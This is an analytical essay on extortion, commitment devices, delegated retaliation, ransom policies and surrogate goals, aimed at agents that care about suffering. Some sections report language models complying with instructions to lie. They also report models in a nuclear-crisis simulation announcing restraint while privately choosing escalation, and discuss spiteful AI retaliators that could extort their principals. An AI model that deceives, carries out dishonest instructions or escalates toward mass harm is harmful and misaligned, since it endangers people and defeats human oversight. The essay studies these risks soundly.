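An agent that gives suffering only some weight can rely on its temper to deter others if they know about it. A suffering minimizer that gets angry might retaliate even when it judges that it shouldn't, and opponents who know this may hesitate. A constraint-bound agent with good self-control might be furious and still not retaliate. AI systems may not have anything like anger, and deliberately giving an agent a temper would be a form of the self-corruption that Kavka describes.

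### Choosing a policy in advance

Some decision theories would allow an agent to retaliate without a machine, a temper or a change of aims. An agent that follows causal decision theory chooses the act with the best effects from now on. One that follows updateless decision theory acts on the policy that would do best on average, judged from before it learned what situation it is in. After a threatener has caused 100 units of suffering, a causal minimizer does nothing, because retaliating would raise the total to 150. An updateless minimizer retaliates if its counter-threat fails to deter, because a policy of retaliating has 15 expected units of suffering, compared with 40 for a policy of not retaliating.

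Gauthier's later rule is stricter, because it rules out an individual counter-threat if carrying it out would leave the agent worse off than never having made it. The updateless minimizer accepts that loss because the policy did better on average across all the situations it might have faced. The obvious objection is that the minimizer knowingly causes 50 units of suffering when doing so can no longer prevent any. Its defenders can reply that an agent willing to make exceptions at that point would have faced the threat more often.

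This defence works only if threateners can tell which kind of agent they face. A threatener who thinks the minimizer will follow causal decision theory won't be deterred, and the retaliation will only add to the suffering. The 44% threshold for a secret device applies here too. It may be easy to meet for an agent whose code the threatener can inspect, but hard for a person who merely says that they follow an unusual decision theory.

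Baumann suggests that updateless reasoning might also discourage agents from making threats. Before learning its position, an agent might think it is equally likely to be a threatener or a target. If its decision is closely enough linked to the decisions of others who reason similarly, its best policy may be never to extort anyone. But a ruthless agent that doesn't reason this way would still make threats.

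An absolute constraint against causing suffering forbids the act of retaliating, whichever decision theory the agent uses. Updateless reasoning could lead a constrained agent to retaliate only if the constraint applied to policies rather than individual acts, and permitted some policies that occasionally require the agent to cause suffering.

### Who commits first

All these devices are useless against a threatener who has already bound himself. Kahn saw the same difficulty when he imagined giving his doomsday machine a code of forbidden Soviet acts and telling the Soviets that any violation would end the world. The Soviets would hurry to build their own machine, and each side would try to publish its code first. Kahn expected the codes to be incompatible, because each would probably begin by forbidding the other side to build such a machine.

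*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes a possible arms race in commitments between AI assistants, whose users would gain by committing before the people they deal with. Such a race favours agents that spend little time checking for errors, so it probably increases the chance of false alarms. In the expected-suffering example, a commitment made too late is as useless as a secret one. If the threatener goes ahead with the usual 0.4 chance when the minimizer commits too late, the minimizer's commitment device must act in time in more than 44% of cases to be worth having.

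*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) describes a game in which the success of a threat depends on the order in which the agents commit. One agent threatens a second, who has to comply unless a third can help. If the third agent commits first, it can nullify the threat with a threat of its own. If it commits last, the second agent knows that help will come too late, and the original threat works.

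Bob must also decide what should set off his device. If it goes off only when Alice presses her button, he has even more reason to pay her, since a refusal could now cost him $11,000 instead of $10,000. Baumann mentions punishing the threat itself, even if the threatener never carries it out. If Bob's device destroyed $2,000 of Alice's money as soon as she threatened him, she would end up $1,000 worse off even if he paid. But she could demand that he both pay and leave her money alone. If neither can reverse their commitment, both buttons get pressed. A suffering minimizer that used this trigger would have to cause suffering in response to a threat that had not yet hurt anyone.

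A threatener can also decide to ignore whatever the target has committed to, and the target can decide to retaliate anyway. Being able to read each other's code doesn't settle which of them should give in. Baumann considers a case where the target never gives in, and the threatener foresees this and makes no threat. He finds it just as plausible that the threatener verifiably commits to carrying out the threat, and the target foresees this and gives in, and he sees no obvious solution.

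If Bob is certain to retaliate, Alice breaks even only if he gives in 71% of the time. She would therefore lose money by ignoring credible counter-threats from people who usually refuse to give in. She might do well against suffering minimizers, who have a strong reason to give in when refusing would lead to both the harm she threatens and their own retaliation.

### Extortion by promising rewards

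Most models of extortion involve punishment. *Non-coercive extortion in game theory* (Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues, 2025) shows that someone can also extort money by committing to pay a reward. In one example, two players each earn €10 if the second player chooses Right. If the second player chooses Left, the first earns €6 and the second €8. An outsider demands €2 from the first player and commits to paying the second player €3 for choosing Left if the first refuses. The second player would then choose Left and earn €11, so the first player does better to pay and keep €8 than to refuse and earn €6.

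The outsider could demand almost €4. He has no reason to pay the reward once she has refused, so his commitment must be binding. Ramírez and colleagues find that 56.25% of all games with two players and two choices each are open to this kind of extortion. Games in which both players already get their best outcome are the most vulnerable, because either player can be the target. The researchers suggest that bots could search for such opportunities on public blockchains and exploit them with smart contracts, programs that carry out agreed terms automatically.

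An extortionist who works this way never has to hurt anyone himself. He could tell an animal charity that he will pay a farmer to use crueller methods unless it gives him money. But he doesn't need to involve a third party if he can punish his target directly. Ramírez and colleagues note that ordinary extortion succeeds in their framework whenever the fee is smaller than the punishment.

In the model, the extortionist moves first, and counteroffers are left for later work. In the example, the first player could refuse and offer the second player slightly more than €1 to keep choosing Right, which would leave her with almost €9. Any suffering-averse agent could use this harmless defence. But the extortionist could promise €7 as easily as €3, since he doesn't expect to pay it. She would then have to offer more than €5 to prevent a loss of €4. If she could commit before he did to a penalty of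 more than €2 for anyone who made such a demand, demanding €2 would no longer be profitable.

### Whom better commitment technology helps

Commitment technology also has peaceful uses. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out that a player can solve the prisoner's dilemma by committing to cooperate if the other player does. But it can support threats too. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives the example of ransomware, which would be more profitable if hackers could guarantee to restore the data of victims who pay.

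Baumann considers it an open question whether such devices favour threateners or targets when both have them. In the bargain over 100, the answer seems to depend on who could already make credible threats. If nobody could, a new device available to everyone would cut the averse side's share from 50 to 45, even if that side had a harmless way to retaliate. If only the ruthless side could, perhaps because of its reputation or temper, the same device would raise the averse side's share from 37.5 to 45. But the device would not help an agent that can retaliate only by causing suffering it counts as worse than the threatener's loss.

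*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* distinguishes unilateral commitment devices, which one agent can use alone, from multilateral ones, which need the consent of several. Multilateral devices are much less useful for extortion because a target would not willingly consent to a threat against itself. Even a constraint-bound agent could join an agreement in which everyone gives up threats and anyone who breaks their word forfeits a deposit.

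*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes earlier proposals in which agents make their commitments depend on what others commit to. Such conditional commitments can make mutual cooperation stable, but they require agents to reveal their commitment strategies or even their source code, which may be impractical. A suffering-averse agent that revealed its code would also reveal how much it minds suffering. A ruthless agent would have little reason to join such a scheme unless it was unsure whether it would make threats or receive them.

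## Delegating retaliation to less scrupulous agents

An agent that would not retaliate itself can hand the decision to someone who would. Schelling observes that extortionists use thugs and sadists to collect their money, and that a government can openly give authority to a military commander whose motives everyone knows. This makes the threat credible because the person who would carry it out doesn't share the employer's reluctance. Schelling adds that a rational player may do well to choose irrational partners.

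Kavka calls such delegates retaliation-agents, and counts machines and the defender's own altered future self among them. But a machine may retaliate by mistake, and defenders who alter themselves corrupt their values. Delegating to a vengeful person seems to avoid both problems, because the defender keeps its values and the delegate can judge whether a warning is real.

### How a delegate changes the outcome

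Schelling gives a numerical example in which the opponent moves first. He doesn't name the moves, but suppose the opponent either yields to the principal or refuses, and then receives a firm or soft reply.

| Opponent's move | Reply | Opponent gets | Principal gets | Delegate gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yields | Firm | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Yields | Soft | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Refuses | Firm | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Refuses | Soft | 5 | 1 | 0 |

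A principal who replies in person will answer a refusal softly, because a soft reply gives the principal 1 and a firm one gives 0. The opponent foresees this, refuses and gets 5. The delegate, however, gains from a firm reply whatever the opponent has done. If the principal irreversibly hands the reply over to the delegate, the opponent can expect 2 from refusing and 3 from yielding, and therefore yields. The principal then gets 5 instead of 1, or 3 if the delegate's 2 is deducted from the principal's payoff.

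A threatener could upset this arrangement with a bribe. After a refusal, a firm reply gives the delegate 1 more than a soft one and the opponent 3 less, so the opponent could offer the delegate 1.5 for a soft reply. That would leave the opponent with 3.5, more than the 3 from yielding. A delegate who works only for a fee is therefore poor protection against a rich threatener. A sadist or a company with a reputation to protect may be harder to bribe. Schelling points out that an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private motorist can, because the company has to think of its later claims.

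A suffering minimizer, too, would want to bribe its delegate not to retaliate. Once the threatener has done the harm, if retaliation would cause 50 more units of suffering, the minimizer would prevent it by giving up resources that could otherwise prevent almost 50 units. A threatener who knows this may expect to escape retaliation without paying anyone. The delegate must therefore be out of the minimizer's reach or indifferent to anything the minimizer could offer.

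### Giving up the last word

Delegating retaliation deters a threatener only if the threatener knows the delegate's motives and powers and believes that the principal can't overrule the delegate. Schelling describes keeping the power of decision as an embarrassment, because whoever holds it can be threatened and can back out. For example, giving South Korean troops access to prisoner-of-war camps let them release prisoners on their own, so the decision no longer rested with the United States. People also argued that European governments should control nuclear weapons because those governments might sometimes be more resolute than Washington.

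A scrupulous principal will find it hard to give up the power to stop its delegate. It appoints a ruthless delegate because it would not retaliate itself, and for the same reason it will want to step in when the delegate is about to retaliate. In the earlier example, retaliation causes 50 units of suffering, and making it certain cuts the chance of a 100-unit harm from 0.4 to 0.1. Suppose again that the chance of the harm rises steadily as retaliation becomes less likely, and that the threatener correctly estimates how likely the principal is to stop the delegate.

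| Chance that the principal stops the delegate | Chance of the threatened harm | Expected suffering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 15 |
| 10% | 0.13 | 19 |
| 25% | 0.175 | 24 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 31 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 40 |

Delegation achieves nothing if the principal can always stop the delegate, and even a one-in-four chance that the principal will intervene removes more than a third of the protection.

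The minimizer would do best to appear to have given up control while secretly keeping it. The threatener would then be certain of retaliation and act only one time in ten, and the minimizer would call off the delegate whenever the threatener did act. Expected suffering would fall to 10 units, less than under a genuine commitment. But any minimizer would want a secret way to intervene, so a threatener who knows the minimizer's values has good reason to suspect that it has one.

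Distance between a principal and its agent can help make a counter-threat credible. Schelling mentions a principal who sends a messenger so far away that they can't communicate again before time runs out. He also notes that a business can use a collecting agency partly so that it can't hear its debtors' pleas. A suffering-averse principal especially needs such arrangements, because pleas are likely to sway it.

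### Delegates in bargaining experiments

Economists have tested delegation in the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to divide a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection leaves both with nothing, so the threat to reject a low offer is a simple counter-threat. In *Strategic Delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) let one side use a delegate. Proposers who used one got a larger share, whether they had to delegate or chose to. This may be because responders were less willing to punish a low offer when rejecting it would also hurt the delegate. The researchers conclude that proposers did not gain because the delegate committed them to a tough offer.

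Responders who used a delegate the proposer couldn't observe did worse than those who decided for themselves, because proposers thought the delegate would be more willing to accept a tough offer. In standard theory, a contract that the other side can't see merely has no value as a commitment.

Both results are discouraging for a suffering-averse target. It needs a delegate who will turn down bad terms, but a threatener may assume that a hired agent just wants to close the deal. A delegate who earns $1 if the parties agree and nothing if they don't has reason to accept an offer of a few cents on the principal's behalf. To prevent this, the principal would have to reward the delegate for rejecting low offers and show the proposer the contract. Schelling recommends something similar, an agent whose salary depends on carrying out the threat and who is not otherwise harmed by doing so. A threatener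 can also send a delegate. If retaliation would hurt an employee who is only doing a job, a target that cares about everyone has another reason not to retaliate.

Market experiments also show that an aggressive contract is not enough. In *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets*, a CESifo working paper from 2000, the owners of two competing firms chose whether to pay their managers for profit alone or add a bonus for sales, which encourages a manager to produce more. In theory, owners should choose the bonus, because a rival who sees it should produce less to avoid flooding the market. They rarely did, and this was sensible because managers facing a rival with a different contract did not behave as the theory predicts. Similarly, a ruthless delegate helps only if the opponent responds by giving way.

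It may also be hard to tell a delegate how much to retaliate. *On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game* studies proposers who set an upper or lower limit on what an intermediary could offer. Within those limits, the intermediaries responded much as they did when a proposer stated the offer he would have liked to make. If other delegates behave the same way, a delegate permitted to retaliate by up to 50 units may treat 50 as a recommendation.

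### Getting others to do what one would rather not

Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, studied a different motive for hiring agents, which is to avoid direct responsibility for selfish or unethical acts. In three laboratory experiments, principals repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients received significantly less when agents decided, in many cases close to nothing. Principals tended to choose the agents who would share the least.

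People behave similarly when they delegate to machines. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), 597 participants were paid one cent per point for reporting ten private die rolls, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others instructed a machine to do it. About 95% of those who reported their own rolls were honest, compared with about 75% of those who had to tell the machine exactly what to report for each number and about 50% of those who picked a set of examples for it to learn from. Among those who only had to set a dial between maximum accuracy and maximum profit, about 15% asked for complete accuracy. A second study with 801 participants, who chose whether to delegate, gave very similar results.

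According to the researchers, the pattern arises because people who spell out a lie have to see themselves as liars, whereas those who turn a dial can leave the details to the machine. Similarly, a principal who would never order anyone to hurt a prisoner might tell a delegate to "make sure nobody threatens us again". The participants were ordinary people tempted by a few cents, so we can infer little from their behaviour about how an agent with a firm constraint would act. But it suggests that feeling comfortable about delegating is poor evidence that the delegation is innocent.

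Köbis and colleagues also tested the delegates in a third study, in which 390 principals wrote instructions in ordinary language, and 975 people and several language models received them. The principals did not clearly ask machines to cheat more than they asked people to. But when the instructions called for the most profitable lie every time, about half of the human agents refused, although complying would have earned them money. GPT-4 overwhelmingly complied, and the researchers found the same pattern with GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Explicit prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

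A principal who wants a reliable retaliator can't hire just anyone, since ordinary people may also refuse at the last moment. Some people in this experiment refused even though they would only have been lying about dice. A delegate willing to cause severe suffering would have to be unusual, and the threatener would have to be able to see that willingness.

Machines may be more obedient, but delegating to them doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people behaved more prosocially when they delegated to machines in a game where group members must contribute enough to avert a shared loss. It also cites a survey of more than 90 experiments which found that people tend to be more selfish when computer players are present, and can often exploit them. A threatener might therefore be bolder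 when facing a machine delegate than a human one, at least until he had seen it retaliate.

### Whether the principal keeps its scruples

If a constraint-bound agent orders a delegate to retaliate, it makes little difference that the victim's pain also depends on the delegate's free choice. The agent still has a part in causing the pain, just as a person who hires a torturer has a part in the torture.

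The case is less clear if the principal appoints a vengeful commander and gives no orders. It may sincerely hope that he never has to act, but it chose him for his readiness to hurt people. Kavka's distinction between risking an accident and risking a deliberate killing applies here, except that someone else would do the killing. A principal that objects to cruelty would have to refuse to appoint him, unless it objects only to performing cruel acts itself and not to taking part in them. In that case it could appoint him, but it would be relying on conduct it condemns.

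Allies are easier to accept as retaliators. If another state has its own weapons and its own reasons to punish an attack on the principal, the principal can tell the threatener so without supplying anything or asking for retaliation. Schelling thinks the American defence treaty with Nationalist China was partly meant to shift the response to a government whose resolve was less in doubt. By contrast, if a British prime minister leaves a nuclear submarine at an ally's disposal after an attack, the prime minister is supplying the missiles. Even an independent ally may want something in return, such as help in its own wars.

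Kavka imagines a good person who refuses to corrupt himself even though doing so would avert a disaster. Kavka writes that we respect this person's love of virtue but suspect him of caring too much about his own purity and too little about other people. A principal that hires a cruel delegate to avoid being cruel itself invites the same suspicion. It is also less consistent than Kavka's good person, because it has made cruelty more likely if deterrence fails.

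Delegation makes retaliation more credible for a suffering minimizer, but no less bad. As with any other commitment, the minimizer has to calculate the expected suffering, including what the delegate might cause. If the delegate would retaliate with 120 units instead of 50, and the chance of the harm stays at 0.1, expected suffering rises from 15 units to 22. That is still better than the 40 units expected with no deterrent, provided that the delegate does nothing else.

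### When the delegate makes demands of its own

A ruthless delegate with a believable weapon is well placed to extort its own principal. The principal cares about suffering, can't take the weapon back, and knows that the delegate would carry out a threat, because it appointed the delegate for that reason. The minimizer's commitment reduced expected suffering by 25 units, so paying the delegate twice, each time with resources that could have prevented 20 units, would more than cancel the benefit.

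The delegate might also hurt people without asking for anything. If this would cause 100 units of suffering, the minimizer should not appoint the delegate when the chance of it happening exceeds 25%. For the delegate that retaliates with 120 units, the limit is 18%.

An ordinary state can protect itself from a delegate by giving it weapons that can't reach the state's own territory. This doesn't work for an agent that cares about everyone, because the delegate can extort it by threatening people anywhere, including the subjects of the threatener it was armed to deter. The agent can instead limit how much suffering the weapons could cause, but they then deter less.

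Schelling mentions cheques that need several signatures, and a principal could similarly require two delegates to agree. Suppose each delegate has a 90% chance of agreeing to retaliate when it should and a 20% chance of wanting to cause 100 units of suffering for its own purposes. If the delegates decide independently, relying on one delegate and requiring two to agree compare as follows.

| | One delegate | Two who must agree |
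|---|---|---|
| Chance of retaliation after an attack | 90% | 81% |
| Expected suffering from attacks and retaliation | 19 | 22 |
| Expected suffering from misuse | 20 | 4 |
| Total | 39 | 26 |

Requiring a second signature weakens deterrence slightly but greatly reduces misuse. A single untrustworthy delegate is barely better than no deterrent. But two ruthless delegates who could profit from the weapon have good reason to conspire, and if they reliably did, the second signature would no longer reduce misuse. The principal can't solve this by giving the second signature to someone with scruples, because that person would refuse to sign after an attack.

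### Building a machine that wants to retaliate

AI systems could make delegation much easier, because a developer can try to give them whatever motives the principal wants. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works to prevent enormous amounts of future suffering, argues for making AI systems less inclined to harm others. It thinks some of the largest risks of such suffering come from agents who cause it deliberately. An agent that values harm for its own sake may also have no interest in finding an agreement that would benefit everyone.

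The Center suggests four ways in which humans may have acquired such preferences. In conflicts between individuals, agents may come to enjoy punishing those who depart from the outcome they want, or harming others because this signals that they will accept large losses to win a dispute. Harming distant relatives or strangers may also improve an individual's relative position, and attacking outsiders may benefit the group. Similar pressures may exist in some AI training, particularly where agents learn by competing with one another. The Center considers it an open question how such training could produce preferences that lead to vast losses of welfare.

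A developer who set out to build a convincing retaliator would deliberately reproduce the first two pressures. A spiteful system, meaning one that gains from others' losses, doesn't need a commitment device, because it would carry out its threat even in a single encounter that nobody else would hear about. For the same reason, it could make credible threats against anyone, including its principal.

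A spiteful agent that values an act of retaliation at 10 and peace at 0 does better when deterrence fails and somebody attacks, so it has a reason to provoke attacks or to treat an ambiguous event as one. A human sadist has the same incentive, but software is easy to copy, and a threatener who stole a spiteful system could turn it against the people it was supposed to protect.

A developer could try to make a system that punishes only proven attacks and gets nothing from the punishment. Such a system would be closer to the obedient models in the dice experiment than to a sadist. Its credibility would depend on who can give it instructions. If the principal can, the threatener will expect the principal to order it to stand down. If nobody can, it will retaliate automatically, and no one will be able to correct its mistakes.

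*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests several remedies for threats and mistaken commitments by AI agents, including keeping humans in the loop and limiting the agents' power to make commitments. Either remedy would make an AI delegate safer but its threats less credible. The political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz reported experimental evidence in 2025 that automation can make nuclear threats more credible because it reduces human control. A suffering-averse principal who accepts the remedies gives up that added credibility.

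### A delegate trained to avoid harm

Most developers train their models to avoid causing harm, which raises the question of how such a model would do as a delegate. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The games lasted 329 turns in total, and territory changed hands during play.

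GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline. It usually announced restraint and then showed it. It lost all four of these games against the other models, even though it had more nuclear power than its opponents, 57% to 43%. Its opponents rated its resolve as highly credible 51% of the time, more often than either rival's, but they believed it would hold back. Claude wrote of one opponent that "their own repeated de-escalation undermines their deterrent threats".

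GPT-5.2 escalated much further when the scenario set a deadline and it faced certain defeat. It won six of eight such games against the other models. On a scale where all-out nuclear war is 1,000, the median of its highest moves rose from 175 to 900. In one game it held back for 18 turns and then launched an expanded nuclear campaign. It described the strikes as limited to military targets, but a random accident built into the simulation turned them into all-out war. In another game, an accident turned its final nuclear warning into all-out war. GPT-5.2 never deliberately chose all-out war, though Gemini did once.

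Payne suggests that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from training that rewards harmless answers, and that this training sets a high threshold for escalation instead of forbidding it. He can't prove this without access to OpenAI's training data, and other differences between the models could explain the result. The deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, so the deadlines may not be the only cause of the change. With so few games, the percentages are rough, and newer models may behave differently.

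If Payne is right, harm-avoidance training makes a delegate show the same restraint that invites aggression against the principal, but doesn't reliably stop it from causing great harm. GPT-5.2 held back long enough to invite aggression, then used nuclear weapons. A constraint-bound principal could not accept such a delegate. A minimizer would get little deterrence from it, because opponents who had seen its restraint did not expect the attack. In two games, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of failing to follow through just before GPT-5.2 destroyed it.

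Choosing a more aggressive model would not clearly help. Across the tournament, opponents de-escalated after only 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions, and after 18% of those involving tactical nuclear use or worse. When Claude played against a copy of itself, each side found the other highly credible, but the game reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and ended by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, although one slowly lost territory. No model in any game chose even a minimal concession, so the simulation may understate how often threats would work on people.

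If a threatener has access to the same model as the principal's AI delegate, he can also test the planned threat on it a thousand times and see how often it retaliates, which he can't do with a human delegate. The principal could keep its version of the model secret or remove the harm-avoidance training, but a secret version deters nobody, and a version without that training is more dangerous to everyone the principal cares about. A model that avoids harm is much better suited to penalties that cause no suffering, such as keeping a deposit or ending trade, and a threatener who tested it could find that it imposes them every time.

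## Refusing demands and redirecting threats

A threatener who tests an AI delegate to see how often it retaliates can also find out how often it gives in. If it never gives in, he gains nothing by threatening it. The same is true of a person or state that he knows will refuse every demand. Such a target needs no counter-threat, and in the earlier example, refusing more than four times in five was enough to make one unnecessary.

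An agent bound by a constraint against causing suffering can sincerely adopt a policy of refusing demands, because refusing doesn't require it to hurt anyone. An agent that tries to minimize suffering also has to consider how often refusing would fail.

### What a failed refusal costs

Suppose ten threateners could each cause 100 units of suffering, and each demands resources that could prevent 20 units. A minimizer that always complies gives up resources that could prevent 200 units. If it always refuses, each threat carried out causes 100 units, so refusing is better only if fewer than two of the ten threateners carry out their threats. A target that counted each threatened harm as only 30 units would do better to refuse even if six carried out their threats.

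In general, always refusing is better than always giving in if the share of threateners who carry out their threats after a refusal is smaller than the demand divided by the threatened harm. If the demand is 20 units and the harm is 100, that limit is 20%. If a threatener can raise the harm to 1,000 units without demanding more, the limit falls to 2%. An agent that minds the threatened suffering more therefore needs a policy that deters threateners more reliably.

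The minimizer also has a reason to abandon the policy as soon as a threat arrives. Looking only at that one demand, it would pay whenever it thought the threatener more than 20% likely to act. He can predict this, so he may not believe that it will never give in. Its best reason to hold out is that paying may attract more demands. If it would otherwise pay this demand and *m* later ones of the same size, it should refuse even a threatener who is certain to act when

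20(1 + *m*) > 100,

which means that *m* must be more than four.

### Evidence from ransom policies

Governments that refuse to ransom hostages assume that payments encourage kidnappers. *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018) traces the American policy to a 1973 incident in Khartoum. Members of the Black September group demanded the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin, among other things, and then murdered the US ambassador and his deputy. In 1975, after studying hostage cases in several countries, Jenkins and a colleague at RAND found no persuasive evidence that refusing concessions deterred kidnappers.

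The strongest evidence that it does comes from Brandt, George and Sandler's *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (2016). They fitted a statistical model to incidents involving three groups of countries, allowing the rate of kidnappings to shift at unknown dates. Jenkins gives the share of cases in which the kidnappers won concessions.

| Hostages' home countries | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
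|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without the United Kingdom | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay ransoms | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Brandt and colleagues estimate that kidnappers' negotiating successes encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more over the whole period from 1978. They conclude that by refusing concessions after 2001, the United States and Britain avoided an 87% rise in the median rate at which kidnappers took their citizens.

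Other researchers found no such effect. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) covers 1,185 Western hostages taken by terrorists, militants and pirates since 2001. The largest groups were 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French and 137 British. The study found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens became hostages. Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center reached a similar conclusion in 2015. According to Jenkins, they found that jihadist kidnappers often seize whoever they happen to come across.

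These findings may be compatible. Kidnappers might have taken many Americans because of American foreign policy, or because so many Americans work abroad, and might still have taken more if Washington had paid ransoms. Totals for each country can't rule this out. But Jenkins points out that the databases are incomplete, and that al-Qaeda's kidnappers in North Africa may have taken continental Europeans simply because they were easier to reach there, which would make paying ransoms look more dangerous than it is.

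The outcomes for hostages are much clearer. Jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from the European Union outside Britain, 33% of the British and 25% of the Americans. ISIS murdered three of the four Americans it held in Syria and the fourth died in captivity, while 14 of its 16 continental European hostages came home. Hatred of the United States may explain part of the gap, although Loertscher and Milton note that jihadists regard France similarly and release far more French hostages.

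A rough calculation shows how hard it is for an agent that minds suffering to refuse. Suppose jihadists take 100 citizens of a country that refuses to pay, and 75 never come home, as the American rate implies. If paying raised the number taken to 187, and the captors freed 81% of them, about 36 would not come home. Paying would have to nearly quadruple the number of kidnappings before more hostages failed to return than under refusal. But the agent would also have to count the captivity of the 87 extra hostages and whatever the kidnappers did with the money, which could easily reverse the result.

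Refusing demands may also just redirect kidnappers to someone who pays. In the early 1970s, Argentina's government refused guerrillas' demands, so the guerrillas began targeting companies instead. Their ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. A government that cares mainly about its own officials might count this as a success, but a suffering minimizer gains little if the kidnappers only change victims.

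Jenkins writes that kidnappers might ignore a policy of refusal because they do not know of it, do not believe it, or want something else, such as publicity. The United States damaged its credibility in the 1980s by secretly selling arms to Iran to get hostages out of Lebanon. Even when governments rescued hostages, terrorists elsewhere chose to believe the rescue was a cover for a payment.

Jenkins thinks what happens to kidnappers matters more than whether anyone pays them. American families routinely pay ransoms in domestic cases, often with the FBI's help, yet such kidnappings are uncommon because the police usually catch the kidnappers and the courts punish them severely. This supports the earlier point that punishment by a third party can deter threats even against people who always pay.

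### Who else is watching

A refusal affects later threats partly through the people who hear about it. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions that a target can announce publicly that it will never give in, so that giving in would damage its reputation. But the threatener may have a reputation to protect too. The forum post *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* compares four situations:

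- With one threatener and one target, such as the two superpowers of the Cold War, neither has comparable onlookers to impress, and the outcome depends on personalities and circumstances.
- With many threateners and one target, the target has a strong reason to refuse, since paying one would encourage the rest. The threatener has no other targets to frighten.
- With one threatener and many targets, refusing is dangerous, because the threatener can make an example of whoever refuses.
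- With many of both, each side wants a tough reputation, and several stable patterns of behaviour are possible.

The third situation undermines the usual argument for refusing. Suppose a threatener has twenty targets, gains 20 from each one that pays and loses 5 by carrying out a threat. When one target refuses, he gains by carrying out the threat if this makes each of the other nineteen about 1.3 percentage points more likely to pay. This is true even if he knew from the start that the target who refused would never pay. He may even hope that somebody refuses.

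Ransom cases can belong to the second or the third situation. A government faces many possible kidnappers, but a group like ISIS also holds hostages from many countries, and murdering the Americans may have frightened other governments into paying. So a government that protects its own citizens from future kidnappings by refusing to pay could also help the kidnappers extort others.

The post distinguishes extortion from brinkmanship, by which it means threatening to wreck a deal unless the other side offers better terms. Someone known for wrecking deals will receive fewer and worse offers, so he has less reason to carry out the threat and the other side can more safely refuse. Extortionists don't have this problem because their targets can't avoid them. Commenters discuss a retailer so large that its suppliers have to sell to it. Its refusal to buy would ruin them, so its position is closer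 to an extortionist's.

A threat to cause suffering affects every suffering-averse agent, so each must also consider what the others will do. Baumann notes that a threatener who demands money from several such agents at once may have difficulty collecting it. Each agent can hope that the others will pay, and each risks paying for nothing if the threatener carries out the threat because someone else refused. If several extortionists compete by making ever larger threats, giving in to all of them may become impossible. This makes a policy of refusing more attractive, but it also makes it more likely that someone carries out a threat.

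### Giving the threatener something harmless to threaten

Refusing demands is meant to prevent threats. An agent can instead accept that threats will come and try to make them harmless by adopting a surrogate goal. This is an added goal of no real importance to the agent, adopted so that threateners will target it instead of what the agent really cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post.

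Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, uses the example of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres in diameter. Suppose Alice might threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob pays her. The plan would then work as follows:

1. Bob comes to mind the creation of such a sphere as much as he minds the mistreatment of the animals.
2. He convinces Alice that he has changed in this way.
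3. Alice demands money and threatens to make the sphere.
4. Bob gives in exactly as often as he would have if she had threatened the animals.
5. If he refuses and Alice carries out her threat, the world has one more platinum sphere and no animal has suffered.

Both kinds of suffering-averse agent could accept this plan, since it never requires them to hurt anyone. Suppose Bob gives in half the time, the threatened mistreatment amounts to 100 units of suffering, and Alice demands resources that could prevent 20 units. If she always carries out the threat when he refuses, the expected suffering is 50 units, and Bob's expected loss is 10 units' worth of resources. If she always switches to the sphere, the expected suffering falls to zero, but the expected loss of resources is still 10.

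A surrogate goal limits the damage from threats without restoring the bargaining power that Bob loses because of them. In the bargain over 100, an averse side that minded a sphere as much as the threatened suffering would still get 37.5 instead of 50. By its original values, it would be better off only if talks failed, because it would then keep its 40 instead of having the equivalent of 10. Baumann acknowledges that surrogate goals don't stop extortionists from gaining resources, or a malicious agent from becoming more powerful that way.

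The surrogate goal also should not affect Bob's behavior when nobody is making threats. Baumann chose the sphere because such objects hardly ever exist. Bob could mind only spheres that someone makes to carry out a threat, but he would then need a reliable way to tell threats from trade. The surrogate goal should not overlap with his original goal either. If it were to prevent murder, a death threat could target both it and his own survival. Alice might still threaten the animals and the sphere at once to increase the pressure. Baumann therefore suggests that Bob should mind larger spheres more, so that a threatener who wants more pressure would plan a bigger sphere instead of also threatening the animals.

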